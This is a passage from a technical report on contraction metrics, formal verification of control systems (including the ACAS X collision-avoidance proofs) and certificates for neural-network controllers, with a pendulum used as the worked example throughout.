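The contraction condition applies to neighbouring motions. To compare two motions that start far apart, an engineer draws a curve between their starting states and lets every point on it move with the system. If the whole curve stays in the contraction region, every small piece of it shrinks, so its total length shrinks too. *Shaping state and time-dependent convergence rates in non-linear control and observer design* (2010) therefore defines the distance between two motions as the length of the shortest path connecting them.

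Two motions can satisfy the contraction condition at all times and still never converge if every path between them leaves the region where the condition holds. The system x' = x − x³ is an example. It has stable rest points at 1 and −1, and its Jacobian, 1 − 3x², is at most −0.08 wherever x is at least 0.6 or at most −0.6. These states satisfy the contraction condition, and no motion that starts among them leaves them. But a motion resting at 1 never approaches one resting at −1, because every path between them crosses the region around 0, where neighbouring motions separate.

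Papers differ in how carefully they state this requirement. *Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Dissipation Potential* (2026) states that any two motions in a contraction region converge if the region is forward invariant. That holds if the region is in one piece, but the example shows that it fails otherwise. Dawson and colleagues state their tracking bound without a separate condition on paths, which is safe when the contraction condition holds on the entire state space. Mao and colleagues state explicitly that bounding the distance between two motions requires a connecting path that stays in the region as it moves, and that a convex, forward invariant region guarantees one.

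Convexity also affects the size of the bound. In a horseshoe-shaped region, two states on opposite tips may be close together, but the shortest path between them inside the region follows the whole curve. The bound starts from the length of that path, so the two motions may move apart at first.

If the metric is constant and the region is convex, it is enough for the two motions to stay in the region. The straight line between them then lies inside it at every instant, even if the original connecting path has left. When the metric varies from state to state, its shortest paths are usually curved and can leave a convex region, so keeping the two motions inside isn't generally enough.

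### Following a moving path

Contraction becomes more useful when the target moves. Suppose the pendulum should follow a planned swing, a\*(t) = 0.5·sin(t), with speed v\*(t). The motor command becomes u = −v + r(t), where r(t) is computed in advance to make the planned swing a possible motion of the closed loop. The rod's energy no longer falls steadily, because the motor has to keep the swing going. But the Jacobian stays the same because r does not depend on the state, so the metric M still applies unchanged.

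The shortcut for constant metrics completes the proof. A state within M-distance 0.5 of the plan differs from it in angle by at most 0.58 radians, so the straight line between them stays within 1.08 radians, well inside the strip. The distance between them shrinks at a rate of at least 0.19, so it never exceeds 0.5. The same calculation and certificate cover any other plan that the closed loop can follow with angles up to 0.5 radians.

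In their tutorial *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021) stress that contraction theory needs no extra conditions for time-varying systems, whereas Lyapunov methods usually do. They also note that combinations of contracting systems, such as one feeding its output to another, can remain contracting. They do not present the method as a replacement for Lyapunov's. Contraction in this form requires exponential convergence, a strong condition that some systems fail to meet because they settle more slowly. It also does not guarantee that the motion the system converges to is safe, since a contracting controller will bring every motion to a wall if the planned path runs through one.

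### Tracking tubes

A contracting system also limits the effect of disturbances. If a disturbance can push neighbouring motions apart at a speed of at most D, as measured by the metric, the distance d between the disturbed motion and the planned one satisfies

d' ≤ −λd + D

so d eventually falls to D/λ or less, up to an arbitrarily small excess. The disturbed motion ends up in a tube of that radius around the plan, provided the tube fits inside the contraction region.

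Suppose an outside turning force of at most 0.1, varying in any pattern, acts on the pendulum at rest. Near the bottom λ is about 0.48, so the tube's radius is 0.21, which corresponds to an angle of at most 14 degrees. This holds for a rod released from rest anywhere within 63 degrees of hanging. The tube is wider than it needs to be. A steady push of 0.1 holds the rod about 6 degrees off the vertical, and even the worst-timed pushes would move it only about 8 degrees.

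The same calculation works for a learned controller if we treat the error of the learned part as one more disturbance, as Tsukamoto and colleagues do. If a neural network is supposed to output −v and is never wrong by more than 0.1, the rod ends up in the same 14-degree tube. Halving the network's error roughly halves the tube. The difficulty is that the 0.1 bound must hold for every state in the region, which an average error on test data does not establish.

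### Control contraction metrics

So far, the metric has described a closed loop whose controller already exists. *Control Contraction Metrics* (Manchester and Slotine, 2015) gives a condition under which a suitable controller exists. It models the machine as x' = f(x) + B(x)u, where B describes how the command u acts on the state. A controller can shrink any gap that its commands affect, so the condition concerns only gaps at right angles to the actuator's directions, with angles measured by the metric M. If all such gaps shrink at rate λ without help from the controller, M is a control contraction metric. A controller then exists that can bring the machine from any starting state onto any motion it is physically capable of.

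A control contraction metric requires much more than being able to reach one target. Manchester and Slotine give an example with two state variables in which a simple control law brings every motion to the origin, and an energy function proves it. But if the second variable starts at zero, it stays at zero whatever the controller does. The system also has two rest points where the second variable is not zero, and no controller can reach them from such a start. The system therefore cannot have a control contraction metric, even though it has an energy certificate for the origin.

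The controller computes a command by finding the shortest path, under the metric, from the planned state to the actual one and adding up small corrections along it. If the metric is constant, the path is a straight line. If the metric varies, the controller must solve an optimisation problem while the machine is running, and its command can jump at states where there are two equally short shortest paths.

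The pendulum's metric M is a control contraction metric at every angle, including those outside the 82-degree strip. The gap that the motor cannot directly affect is one in which the speed difference is minus half the angle difference. Such a gap closes at rate ½ whatever gravity does. One controller that exploits this is

u = u\* + sin(a) − sin(a\*) − (a − a\*) − (v − v\*)

where u\* is the command in the plan. It cancels the error due to gravity and replaces it with an artificial spring, so that every gap closes at rate ½. With this controller the rod can follow a plan that carries it to the top and holds it there.

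Manchester and Slotine set no limit on the command. If the plan is to stand upright and the rod is hanging at rest, the first command is π, more than three times the strongest pull of gravity. A motor limited to 0.5 could not deliver that, so the guarantee would not apply.

### Searching for a metric

The main practical advantage of control contraction metrics is that the search for one is convex when written in terms of the inverse of the metric M. Any weighted average of two solutions is then also a solution, so a program cannot get stuck at a poor local optimum. By contrast, the set of energy functions that a controller could make decrease may consist of separate pieces.

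For polynomial systems, sum-of-squares programming can search for metrics. It proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. *Stability and Robustness Analysis of Nonlinear Systems via Contraction Metrics* applies this technique to contraction regions. The computation required rises steeply with the number of variables. Mao and colleagues avoid much of that computation for systems that split into nearly independent directions, and they computed certificates for systems with up to 1,000 such directions. Sum-of-squares search became impractical at much smaller sizes.

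A program can also learn the metric. In *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, Victor Preciado studies a loop in which a learner proposes a metric and a sound verifier either certifies it or returns the states where certification failed. The learner then adds those states to its training data and tries again. His main test is the system

x₁' = −x₁, x₂' = −x₂ + x₁²

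on the box where both variables lie between −2 and 2, with a required rate of 0.4. He built the system so that it has a known contraction metric with rate 1. Ordinary distance fails wherever |x₁| exceeds 0.6, so the learner, which starts close to it, has something to find.

The verifier tests the condition at the points of a grid and requires a margin at each one, large enough to cover the states in between. Preciado ran each setting 20 times:

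| Grid | Margin that the learner aims for | Runs certified |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Fixed | 1 of 20 |
| Coarse | Raised to exceed the verifier's current requirement | 0 of 20 |
| Fine | Raised to exceed the verifier's current requirement | 19 of 20 |

The fixed and rising margins failed on the coarse grid for different reasons. With a fixed margin, the learner met its own training condition, which was weaker than the verifier's, and had nothing left to correct. A metric can be valid at that point and still be uncertified. With a rising margin, the learner produced metrics that varied more and more sharply from state to state. This increased the margin needed for verification, in some runs by a factor of millions, and the training margin never reached it.

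The fine grid seems to have mattered more than the training method. In a matched comparison on that grid, Preciado switched off both of his proposed improvements, the rising margin and a rescaling of the condition, and the plain version certified all 20 runs.

### When a constant metric is enough

After these experiments, Preciado checked a constant metric on the same box, the diagonal matrix diag(12, 1). The matrix in the contraction condition is then

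[[−14.4, 2x₁], [2x₁, −1.2]]

Its determinant is 17.28 − 4x₁², which is at least 1.28 on the box, so the condition holds. This metric required no training, and its overshoot factor is √12, or about 3.5, compared with 7.7 for the learned metric that the paper describes in most detail.

Motions can leave this box: from the corner (2, 2), x₂ rises to 2.25 before it falls back. The condition holds everywhere in the box, but that alone guarantees nothing while a motion is outside. Preciado therefore limits his claims about the distance between motions to cases that meet the connecting-path condition. For diag(12, 1) the problem is easy to fix, because the matrix above does not depend on x₂, so the condition holds on the whole strip where |x₁| is at most 2. This strip is convex, and no motion leaves it, since |x₁| always shrinks. Any two motions that start in the box therefore converge at rate 0.4,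 even if they leave it for a while.

Preciado also tried a small neural network as the metric. Of 20 runs, 13 gave a metric that could be certified on a still finer grid, but only one of those 13 metrics passed on the grid used for the polynomial metrics. The neural metric was unnecessary here because diag(12, 1) already meets the requirement.

The same appears to be true of his pendulum test, which uses the same pendulum as this report's running example, with angles and speeds between −1 and 1. At a required rate of 0.2, the loop certified polynomial metrics in 19 of 20 runs. The constant metric M also passes, with a rate of 0.23 at the edge of the box and an overshoot factor of 1.7. The highest rate from a learned metric was 0.256, but all the learned metrics had overshoot factors of at least 4.5.

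Learning could help more in harder cases, though the results there are weaker. In a constructed system with three variables, the loop certified 11 of 20 runs. Another test used a published model of two generators in a power grid, which behaves like a pendulum with half the damping, held at 60 degrees by a constant turning force. Preciado compared three training methods on boxes of three sizes. On the smallest, they certified 20, 18 and 20 of 20 runs, and a constant metric also worked. On the two larger boxes, no method certified any runs. Rechecking the final candidates with about eight times the verification budget certified two more, both on the middle box, where the fixed constant metric had failed. These two are the study's best sign that a learned metric can succeed where a simple one does not, although Preciado did not search for other constant metrics.

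Motions can also leave these boxes. Preciado therefore uses the generators' energy to mark out a smaller set inside each box that motions cannot leave, as was done with E for the pendulum. A certified metric then proves that every motion in that set converges to the state where the generators run in step.

### Margin and model error

A metric that satisfies the condition with room to spare also tolerates some error in the equations. Suppose the matrix in the condition has no eigenvalue above −η, so that η is the margin. Suppose also that the real machine follows x' = f(x) + d(x), where the error d has size at most ε₀ and its Jacobian has size at most ε₁. Preciado proves that the real machine still contracts in the same region if

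η > με₀ + 2qε₁

where μ limits how quickly the metric changes from state to state and q is again the upper bound on its eigenvalues. Whatever margin is left over, divided by 2q, adds to the guaranteed rate.

If the metric is constant, μ is zero, and only the error's variation between states matters, not its size. For example, an unmodelled constant force pushes neighbouring motions equally, so it does not change the gap between them. It can still push both motions out of the region, so the engineer has to check again that the region is invariant for the real machine.

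A model whose gravity term is 10% too weak breaks the energy proof with E, but the contraction proof still holds. On the box with angles and speeds between −1 and 1, M has a margin of 0.5 when λ is set to zero. The gravity error has ε₁ = 0.1, and q is 1.5, so the error reduces the margin by 0.3. The remaining 0.2 guarantees a rate of 0.067. Putting the stronger gravity directly into the Jacobian gives a rate of 0.27. The theorem is more conservative because it assumes that the error acts in the worst direction at every state. The states within distance 0.86 of rest, as measured by M, form a convex set inside the box, and this set is invariant under either value of gravity.

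The tolerance can be very small for learned metrics. One of Preciado's learned metrics had a margin of 0.0386 on the polynomial system. For the kind of error he tested, that margin allowed the modelled rates of change to be off by about 0.003, on a box where the state moves at speeds up to 6. The condition still held at every sampled state when the error was four times larger, which suggests the bound is conservative, but checking samples cannot certify the larger error.

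Preciado also fitted a model to 300 noiseless observations of the same system, certified a metric for the fitted model and transferred the certificate to the true system. The error terms used up about 95% of the margin, even though the fit was almost perfect. He calculated those terms from the true equations, which he had written himself. For a real machine, ε₁ is the harder number to obtain, because a model can closely match every measured rate of change and still have the wrong slope between the measurements.

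## Formal proof

A formal proof is a derivation in which a machine has checked every step, and its conclusion holds at every point of a stated domain. The energy and contraction arguments for the pendulum were short enough to redo by hand, but a reader can miss a wrong sign even in short algebra, and nobody can work through a neural network with millions of operations by hand.

Before a program can check a claim, an engineer has to write it as a formula. "The motor never adds energy", for example, becomes v·u ≤ 0 for every speed v in the box. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish verification, which tries to prove such a claim for all cases, from falsification, which only searches for a violation. A falsifier that finds nothing has proved nothing. Model checking, which explores every possible run, suits systems with finitely many states. For the pendulum, a proof has to deal with whole sets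 of states at once. Five methods do this in different ways:

| Method | What it accepts | Possible answers | What limits its scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-of-squares programming | Polynomials | Proof or no result | Number of variables and degree |
| Satisfiability solvers for real arithmetic | Polynomials; some solvers also take sines and exponentials | Proof, counterexample, near miss or timeout | Number of variables and size of the network |
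| Bound propagation with splitting | Formulas built from standard operations, including neural networks | Verified, falsified or unknown | Number of boxes to check |
| Reachable-set computation | Laws of motion with a given set of starting states | Safe for a given time, or no result | Error that builds up from step to step |
| Theorem proving in differential dynamic logic | Programs combined with differential equations | Proof or no result | Human effort and the final arithmetic |

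### Sums of squares

Sum-of-squares programming, which can search for contraction metrics, can also prove other polynomial conditions. For example, writing x² − 2xy + 2y² as (x − y)² + y² shows that it is never negative. To find such expressions, a program lists in a vector z the products of variables that might appear inside the squares. It then searches for a symmetric matrix Q with no negative eigenvalues such that the polynomial equals z<sup>T</sup>Qz.

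The method can also prove a claim on part of the state space. For the earlier example x' = −x + x³ with V = x²/2, it can prove that V never rises between −1 and 1, because −V' = x²(1 − x²) is a square multiplied by a factor that is never negative there. The pendulum's sine is not a polynomial, but an engineer can replace sin(a) and cos(a) with two new variables, s and c, and add the condition s² + c² = 1.

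Q has one row for each product in z. For a polynomial of degree 6, Q has 10 rows if there are two variables and 455 if there are twelve. A failed search doesn't refute the claim, because some polynomials are never negative but can't be written as a sum of squares of polynomials. One example is x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1.

### Solvers for real arithmetic

A satisfiability solver proves a claim by showing that no counterexample exists in the domain. For polynomials, quantifier elimination can in principle always decide whether one exists, but it is often too slow to use because its running time grows steeply with the number of variables.

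Solvers that also accept sines and exponentials, such as dReal, work to a tolerance. They either prove that no violation exists or return a state that comes within the tolerance of violating the claim but may not actually violate it. For example, the controller u = −v is correct and always satisfies the claim v·u ≤ 0. But at v = 0 the product is zero, which is within 0.001 of being positive, so a solver with a tolerance of 0.001 may return this state.

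Neural networks add many cases for a solver to check. A common building block, the ReLU, leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a solver can treat it as a choice between two straight lines. Fifty ReLUs give about a quadrillion combinations, although a good solver rules out most of them without trying each one. Li and colleagues say these solvers scale poorly because they make limited use of parallel computation on graphics processors.

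### Bounding and splitting

Suppose training has produced a network for the pendulum that should output −v but is slightly wrong, so that u = 0.05 − v. The claim is that v·u is never positive for speeds from 0 to 2. The simplest check takes a range of speeds, works out the range of u, and multiplies the extremes:

| Speeds | Range of u | Bounds on v·u | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | −1.95 to −0.05 | −3.9 to −0.005 | Proved |
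| 0 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.005 to 0.005 | Inconclusive |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0 | −0.005 to 0 | Proved |
| 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.0025 | False: at 0.025, v·u = 0.000625 |

The first two rows cover the whole domain. The last two split the inconclusive range in half, which proves the claim for the upper half. The bounds alone do not refute the claim in the lower half, because an upper bound can be higher than any value the formula takes. Trying the midpoint gives the counterexample.

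The counterexample reveals a real fault. At low forward speeds the motor pushes the rod along instead of braking it. The rod therefore comes to rest about 2.9 degrees from straight down, where gravity balances the leftover command of 0.05.

Multiplying ranges ignores the connection between v and u. For example, their sum is always 0.05, but adding their ranges for speeds from 0 to 0.1 gives a range from −0.05 to 0.15. Alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, preserves much of this connection by bounding each operation above and below by linear functions of its inputs. If the input x to a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, for instance, its output is at most (x + 1)/2. The verifier starts at the output and substitutes these bounds backwards, operation by operation, until it has one linear bound in terms of the state.

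For v + u, this gives exactly 0.05. For v·u with speeds from 0 to 0.1, the best linear bound of this kind lowers the maximum from 0.005 to 0.0025. That is still above zero, so the program would have to split the range.

Alpha-beta-CROWN accepts formulas made of arithmetic, trigonometric functions and common neural network components. It first searches for a counterexample by following the gradient from many starting points. If it finds none, it bounds the formula over the whole input box, then splits any box it cannot decide, often along the side where the linear bound varies most. It keeps searching for counterexamples in the smaller boxes. If time runs out while boxes remain undecided, it returns "unknown".

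A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once, but the number needed can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, as the number of test runs on a grid does. Splitting only the undecided boxes helps most when the claim holds by a wide margin over most of the domain.

The domain given to alpha-beta-CROWN must be a box, but energy certificates usually apply to sublevel sets. Li and colleagues solve this by requiring every state in the box to meet at least one of two conditions. For the pendulum's repaired energy function W, with the correct controller, the claim is that every state in the box satisfies either W ≥ 0.875 or W' ≤ −0.4W. States outside the sublevel set meet the first condition, so only those inside it need to meet the second.

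### Leaving out the target

As with the Lyapunov conditions, approximate bounds can fail near the target even if the controller has no fault. For example, if u = −v, multiplying the ranges on any interval from −w to w gives v·u an upper bound of w², which is positive however small w is. Further splitting always leaves an inconclusive interval around zero, unless a split lands exactly on zero.

Verifiers often leave out a small neighbourhood of the target for this reason. Li and colleagues give a condition for continuous-time systems that uses two levels of the energy V, c₁ < c₂. The verifier checks that V' ≤ −κV, for some positive κ, only where V lies between these levels. It also checks that the motion does not point out of the box at any point on its edge where V ≤ c₂. If both checks pass, every motion that starts in the box with V ≤ c₂ reaches the inner set, where V ≤ c₁, in finite time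 and stays there.

The faulty network passes a check of this kind. Its extra command of 0.05 raises W' by at most 0.05·√(2W), so W' ≤ −0.2W still holds wherever W is between 0.125 and 0.875 around the hanging position. A rod that starts there with W below 0.875 reaches the inner set within 10 units of time. That set includes angles up to about 33 degrees, so a rod that never hangs straight can still satisfy the certificate. A "verified" result that leaves out a neighbourhood means little unless the engineer also states its size.

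### Reachable sets

A reachability program starts from a set of states and computes a set that is certain to contain every state the system can reach one step later. Repeating this gives a tube around all possible motions. If the tube contains no unsafe states, the system is safe for the period the tube covers. If it contains some, the system may still be safe, because the computed sets are larger than the true ones.

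This excess can grow quickly. For small swings with the motor off, the pendulum's states rotate in the plane of angle and speed. If a program starts with a square and, after every eighth of a swing, encloses the rotated square in a new upright one, the sides grow by a factor of √2 each time. After one full swing they are 16 times too long, although the true set has returned to where it began.

Zonotopes avoid much of this growth. A zonotope is the set of points reached from a centre by adding a multiple, between −1 and 1, of each vector in a list. Rotating a zonotope gives another zonotope, with no approximation. Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, note that the computation required by many methods of this type grows only polynomially with the number of state variables, whereas for simulation-based methods it grows exponentially.

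A tube covers a limited time, but an engineer can extend the result indefinitely with a set that the system keeps returning to. Digital controllers choose a new command at fixed intervals. If every motion that starts in the set at one command is back in it by the next, and stays safe in between, the same argument applies to every later interval. The motion may leave the set between commands.

### Theorem proving

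Theorem provers work with symbols, so one proof can cover a whole family of machines. Differential dynamic logic (dL) describes a controlled machine as a program that mixes ordinary instructions with differential equations. Its formula [α]P means that P holds after every run of program α. The prover KeYmaera X applies fixed rules that break such a formula into smaller ones until only arithmetic is left.

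Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, use the example of a car that must stop before an obstacle. The car can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B, and a disturbance can add up to d to its acceleration. It makes a new choice at least every T seconds. The proof rests on one condition that always holds, an invariant: the distance to the obstacle is greater than

v²/(2(B − d)),

the distance the car needs to stop under the worst disturbance. Braking preserves this condition. The controller may accelerate only if the condition will still hold after T more seconds at the highest possible acceleration.

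At 20 metres per second, with B = 8 and d = 1, the car needs 28.6 metres to stop. With A = 2 and T = 0.1 seconds, it may accelerate only if the obstacle is more than 31.5 metres away. The proof holds for any positive A, B and T, as long as the brakes are stronger than the disturbance.

No algorithm can find a proof for every true formula of this kind. Engineers therefore combine automatic search with steps they write themselves, and the most important of these is usually the invariant.

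### The proof for ACAS X

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to succeed TCAS, which dates from the 1970s. It tells pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed, but never to turn. It is meant to stop two aircraft from coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It picks its advice from a table of scores that its designers computed by optimising against a probabilistic model of encounters.

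The table is too large for a direct proof, with half a trillion or more cases according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021). In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues therefore left the table out of the proof. For each type of advice, they worked out the region of positions and speeds in which following that advice prevents a near collision, and proved in KeYmaera X that the region is safe. They then compared the table with these regions.

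Suppose two aircraft are flying level towards each other at the same height, closing at 800 feet per second, and one pilot is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. If the pilot reacts at once with the minimum acceleration of a quarter of gravity, gaining 100 feet takes about 5.6 seconds. The advice is therefore safe only if the aircraft are more than about 4,950 feet apart. If the pilot flies level for 5 seconds before reacting, the required distance grows by 4,000 feet. The theorem also covers pilots who climb harder than the minimum, so it applies to infinitely many responses.

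The proof makes several assumptions:

- There are only two aircraft, and their horizontal velocity relative to each other is constant.
- The other aircraft, the intruder, keeps a constant vertical speed.
- The pilot who receives the advice starts to follow it within a set delay and with at least a set acceleration.
- That pilot's vertical acceleration never exceeds a fixed limit.

The delays, accelerations and speeds appear in the proof as symbols, so the theorem still applies when a new version of ACAS X changes their values.

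Some advice is acceptable only because the system can correct it later. For such advice, Jeannin and colleagues proved a more lenient condition, in which the pilot follows the first advice for a limited time and then receives a stronger or opposite instruction. They wrote every safe region in two ways. One refers to all future times and was easier to prove safe. The other is an explicit formula that a computer can evaluate quickly for a given encounter. KeYmaera X checked that the two are equivalent.

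*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) says the KeYmaera X proof took hundreds of hours of human work. It also presents a method that automatically derives the explicit formula from the aircraft's path.

### What the comparison found

Jeannin and colleagues checked the explicit formulas at all 648 billion combinations of values stored in the table of one development version of ACAS X. This took about eight days on 480 processor cores. They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advice failed the safety condition while some other available advice passed it. They repeated the check for 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration:

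| Condition | Counterexamples | Share of states |
|---|---|---|
| The advice must be safe even if followed forever | 14.8 to 15.5 billion | 2.3 to 2.4% |
| A later instruction may correct the advice | 32 to 899 million | 0.005 to 0.14% |

The lenient condition is closer to how ACAS X works, because the system can revise its advice. Under that condition, the count depended heavily on what the pilot might do before responding. For the longest delay, the count rose from 32 million to 899 million as the permitted acceleration rose from almost zero to half that of gravity.

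A counterexample of this kind doesn't necessarily lead to a collision, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary. The lenient condition, for example, effectively fixes the correcting instruction in advance, whereas ACAS X can wait to see how the pilot responds. The designers also deliberately accepted some risk, because pilots may reject a system that interrupts them too often. Still, the counterexamples are millions of specific situations in which a provably safe alternative existed, and the designers can examine each one.

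Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table rather than a verification. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between stored values, and the check did not cover the states in between. The check also assumed exact knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. The theorem about the safe regions is formally proved, but the actual system was compared with those regions only at a very large, finite number of states.

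Cleaveland and colleagues later relaxed the assumption about the intruder. They model the encounter as a game in which the pilots choose independently, and prove that the pilot with ACAS X always has a manoeuvre that avoids a near collision. The intruder may change its vertical speed or, in one model, its horizontal course. The proof still depends on a limit on how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre, since no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft. The guarantee is also different, because it shows that a safe response exists, not that every response the advice permits is safe.

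### Turning reachable sets into checkable proofs

Reachability programs are fast and mostly automatic, but Hellwig and colleagues point out that the programs round their numbers and that their code is too heavily optimised to prove correct with reasonable effort. These problems are smaller in KeYmaera X, but its general method for arithmetic can't handle the large formulas that reachable sets produce. Hellwig and colleagues therefore use the fast program to find a set that the system keeps returning to, and use KeYmaera X only to check it.

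The process starts with a zonotope of states and commands from the reachability program. The zonotope's rounded numbers are converted to exact fractions. KeYmaera X then proves that every motion stays close to a certain polynomial in time, within a stated error. This yields a second zonotope that contains every state the system can reach by the next command. The last step shows that the second zonotope lies inside the first.

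A set of numbers called a witness can prove that one zonotope lies inside another. For example, a zonotope with centre (0.1, 0) and vectors (0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, −0.5) fits inside the square of points whose coordinates both lie between −1 and 1, because its first coordinate is at most 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.9 in absolute value and its second is at most 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. When the outer shape is also a general zonotope, the witness expresses the inner centre and vectors in terms of the outer ones, and containment is checked with the same kind of addition. Finding the witness requires an optimisation program, but matrix arithmetic and comparisons are enough to check it.

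Exact optimisation would be slow, so Hellwig and colleagues find the witness with ordinary rounded arithmetic. They prove that an approximate witness is enough if it satisfies the size condition by a margin larger than the effect of its error. A mistake in the optimisation program therefore cannot make a false claim pass the check, though it can make the check fail.

The demonstrations are less complete than the theory. Both examples, a sliding mass and a simplified jet engine, have two state variables. For the sliding mass, the evidence for the final containment is a plot inspected by eye, although the paper's theorem could be used to prove it formally. The polynomial's stated error for the mass is about a ten-millionth of a metre per 0.1-second interval, but the disturbance in the model can move the mass by 0.01 metres in that time, so the machine-checked bound appears to describe the motion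 without the disturbance.

### Who checks the checker

A "falsified" answer is easy to confirm, since anyone can put v = 0.025 into v(0.05 − v) and see that the result is positive. But a "verified" answer may depend on thousands of boxes that the program has already discarded, so the user has to trust the program.

Li and colleagues give a theorem that the bounds from their method are sound. The theorem covers the algorithm, but an implementation can still contain programming errors and also has to deal with rounding. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged, because the next larger number the format can store is 100,000,008. A program that adds 1 and then subtracts 100,000,000 therefore gets 0, while one that subtracts first gets 1.

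A verifier and the chip in a robot may add the same terms in different orders, and so compute slightly different functions. The difference is usually tiny, but large values that nearly cancel can magnify it. Someone who wanted an unsafe network to pass verification could build in such a cancellation.

Rounding can make a proved claim false, even for the pendulum's simple network. The claim v·u ≤ 0 holds for speeds from 0.05 to 0.1, but with no margin at 0.05, where u is exactly zero. The 32-bit format can't store 0.05 exactly and uses a number about 0.7 billionths larger. If the measured speed is in a more precise format, the command at speed 0.05 is slightly positive, so the claim is false for the controller as it runs, although the effect on the rod is negligible.

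Rounding errors have two common remedies. A verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its own rounding cannot make a false claim look true. An engineer can also require a margin larger than any rounding error in the deployed controller. If the range of speeds starts at 0.051 instead of 0.05, the largest value of v·u is −0.000051, which leaves ample room for errors of a billionth.

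A verifier can also reduce the need for trust by returning a proof with its answer, for a much smaller program to check. For the pendulum's network, the proof could list the ranges 0.051 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 2, with the upper bounds −0.000051 and −0.005. The checker would confirm that the ranges cover the whole domain and recompute both bounds in exact fractions. If those checks passed, the result would hold however the verifier chose the ranges, even if its search contained a mistake. For a large network, the list may contain millions of boxes, each with its own chain of bounds, so the proof can be very large and slow to check exactly.

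Theorem provers also depend on other software. The ACAS X proofs used the commercial program Mathematica for their final arithmetic, so an error in Mathematica could affect the result even if KeYmaera X applied every rule correctly. The witnesses of Hellwig and colleagues reduce this dependence by replacing the hardest calls to such a program with simple arithmetic.

A proof checker cannot verify that the engineer has written down the right claim or the right equations. Fulton and Platzer state that their guarantee holds only if the differential equations accurately describe the real surroundings. A proof that the pendulum's motor never adds energy would still be valid if someone placed a glass in the rod's path, but it would not show that the rod will miss the glass.

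## Certificates for neural-network controllers

A verifier can only check an existing network, so if it returns "falsified" or "unknown", the engineer needs a different controller, a different certificate or both. A network trained only for performance may also have no certificate that anyone can find. Researchers therefore often train the controller and its certificate together. Some feed the verifier's counterexamples back into training, and others include the verifier's bounds in the training loss.

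### Learning from counterexamples

Counterexample-guided synthesis searches for a controller and its certificate together, using the same loop that Preciado used for contraction metrics. The learner proposes a pair that meets the required conditions at every state on a stored list. If the verifier finds a state where the pair violates a condition, it adds that state to the list and the learner tries again. The loop ends when the verifier proves that the pair meets every condition or when time runs out.

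For the pendulum, the loop is short enough to run by hand. Let the controller be u = −bv and the certificate W = E + k·v·sin(a), so that the learner chooses two numbers instead of thousands. W then changes at the rate

W' = −(b − k·cos(a))v² − bk·v·sin(a) − k·sin²(a)

The task is to make W fall at every state except the target, for angles up to 90 degrees either side of hanging.

| Round | Proposal | Counterexample |
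|---|---|---|
| 1 | b = 1, k = 0 | Angle 1, speed 0: W' = 0 |
| 2 | b = 1, k = 1.5 | Angle 0, speed 1: W' = 0.5 |
| 3 | b = 1, k = 0.9 | Angle 0.1, speed −0.45: W' = 0.01 |
| 4 | b = 1, k = 0.5 | None |

The first proposal is the plain energy, which stops falling whenever the rod pauses. The last is the repaired energy function from the section on energy certificates. The third met the condition at both stored states but failed elsewhere, which only a check of the whole domain revealed. The learner could also have removed the second counterexample by making the controller brake harder, because W' at that state equals k − b. Training the controller and certificate together lets the learner change the controller to suit the certificate.

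Neural Lyapunov Control, by Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao (2019), applies the same loop to neural networks. It uses the solver dReal to find counterexamples and retrains both the certificate and the controller on them, according to *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024). Later work extended it to unknown systems and to controllers that act in discrete steps. Cao and colleagues cite it among the methods that relax the exact conditions, for example by excluding a neighbourhood of the target.

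Nothing guarantees that the loop will end. Correcting the network's output at one state can break the condition at a neighbouring one. Each round also requires verifying the whole domain again.

### What a training loss measures

A neural network learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how badly it breaks the conditions at the sampled states. In the loss that Mandal and colleagues use, a sampled state adds nothing if the certificate falls there by at least the required amount plus a small margin, and otherwise adds the shortfall. A loss of zero means that every sampled state passes with that margin, but the conditions may still fail at other states.

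The gaps between samples matter more as the number of variables grows. Suppose the conditions fail inside a box that spans a tenth of the domain's width in each variable. With two variables, the box fills 1% of the domain, and about 100 of 10,000 random samples will land in it. With ten variables, it fills one ten-billionth of the domain, and a million random samples will all miss it with 99.99% probability. The loss can then reach zero for a false certificate.

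A certificate's conditions can be checked on a grid of points, with a margin to cover the gaps between them, as in Preciado's work. But with ten variables, even a coarse grid of ten values per variable has ten billion points. Some researchers skip the formal check and rely on violations becoming rarer as the data grows. Mandal and colleagues point out that this gives no rigorous guarantee.

### Reaching a goal while avoiding danger

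Many tasks combine a goal with a danger, such as docking a spacecraft without ever approaching too fast. Mandal and colleagues use a single function V for both parts. For a controller that acts in steps, they require numbers β < α and ε > 0 such that

V ≤ β at every starting state

V falls by at least ε in the next step, at every state outside the goal where V ≤ β

V ≥ α at every unsafe state

A motion that starts with V at most β cannot reach an unsafe state, because V falls by at least ε at every step until the motion reaches the goal. If V is never negative, then with β = 1 and ε = 0.01 the motion reaches the goal within 100 steps.

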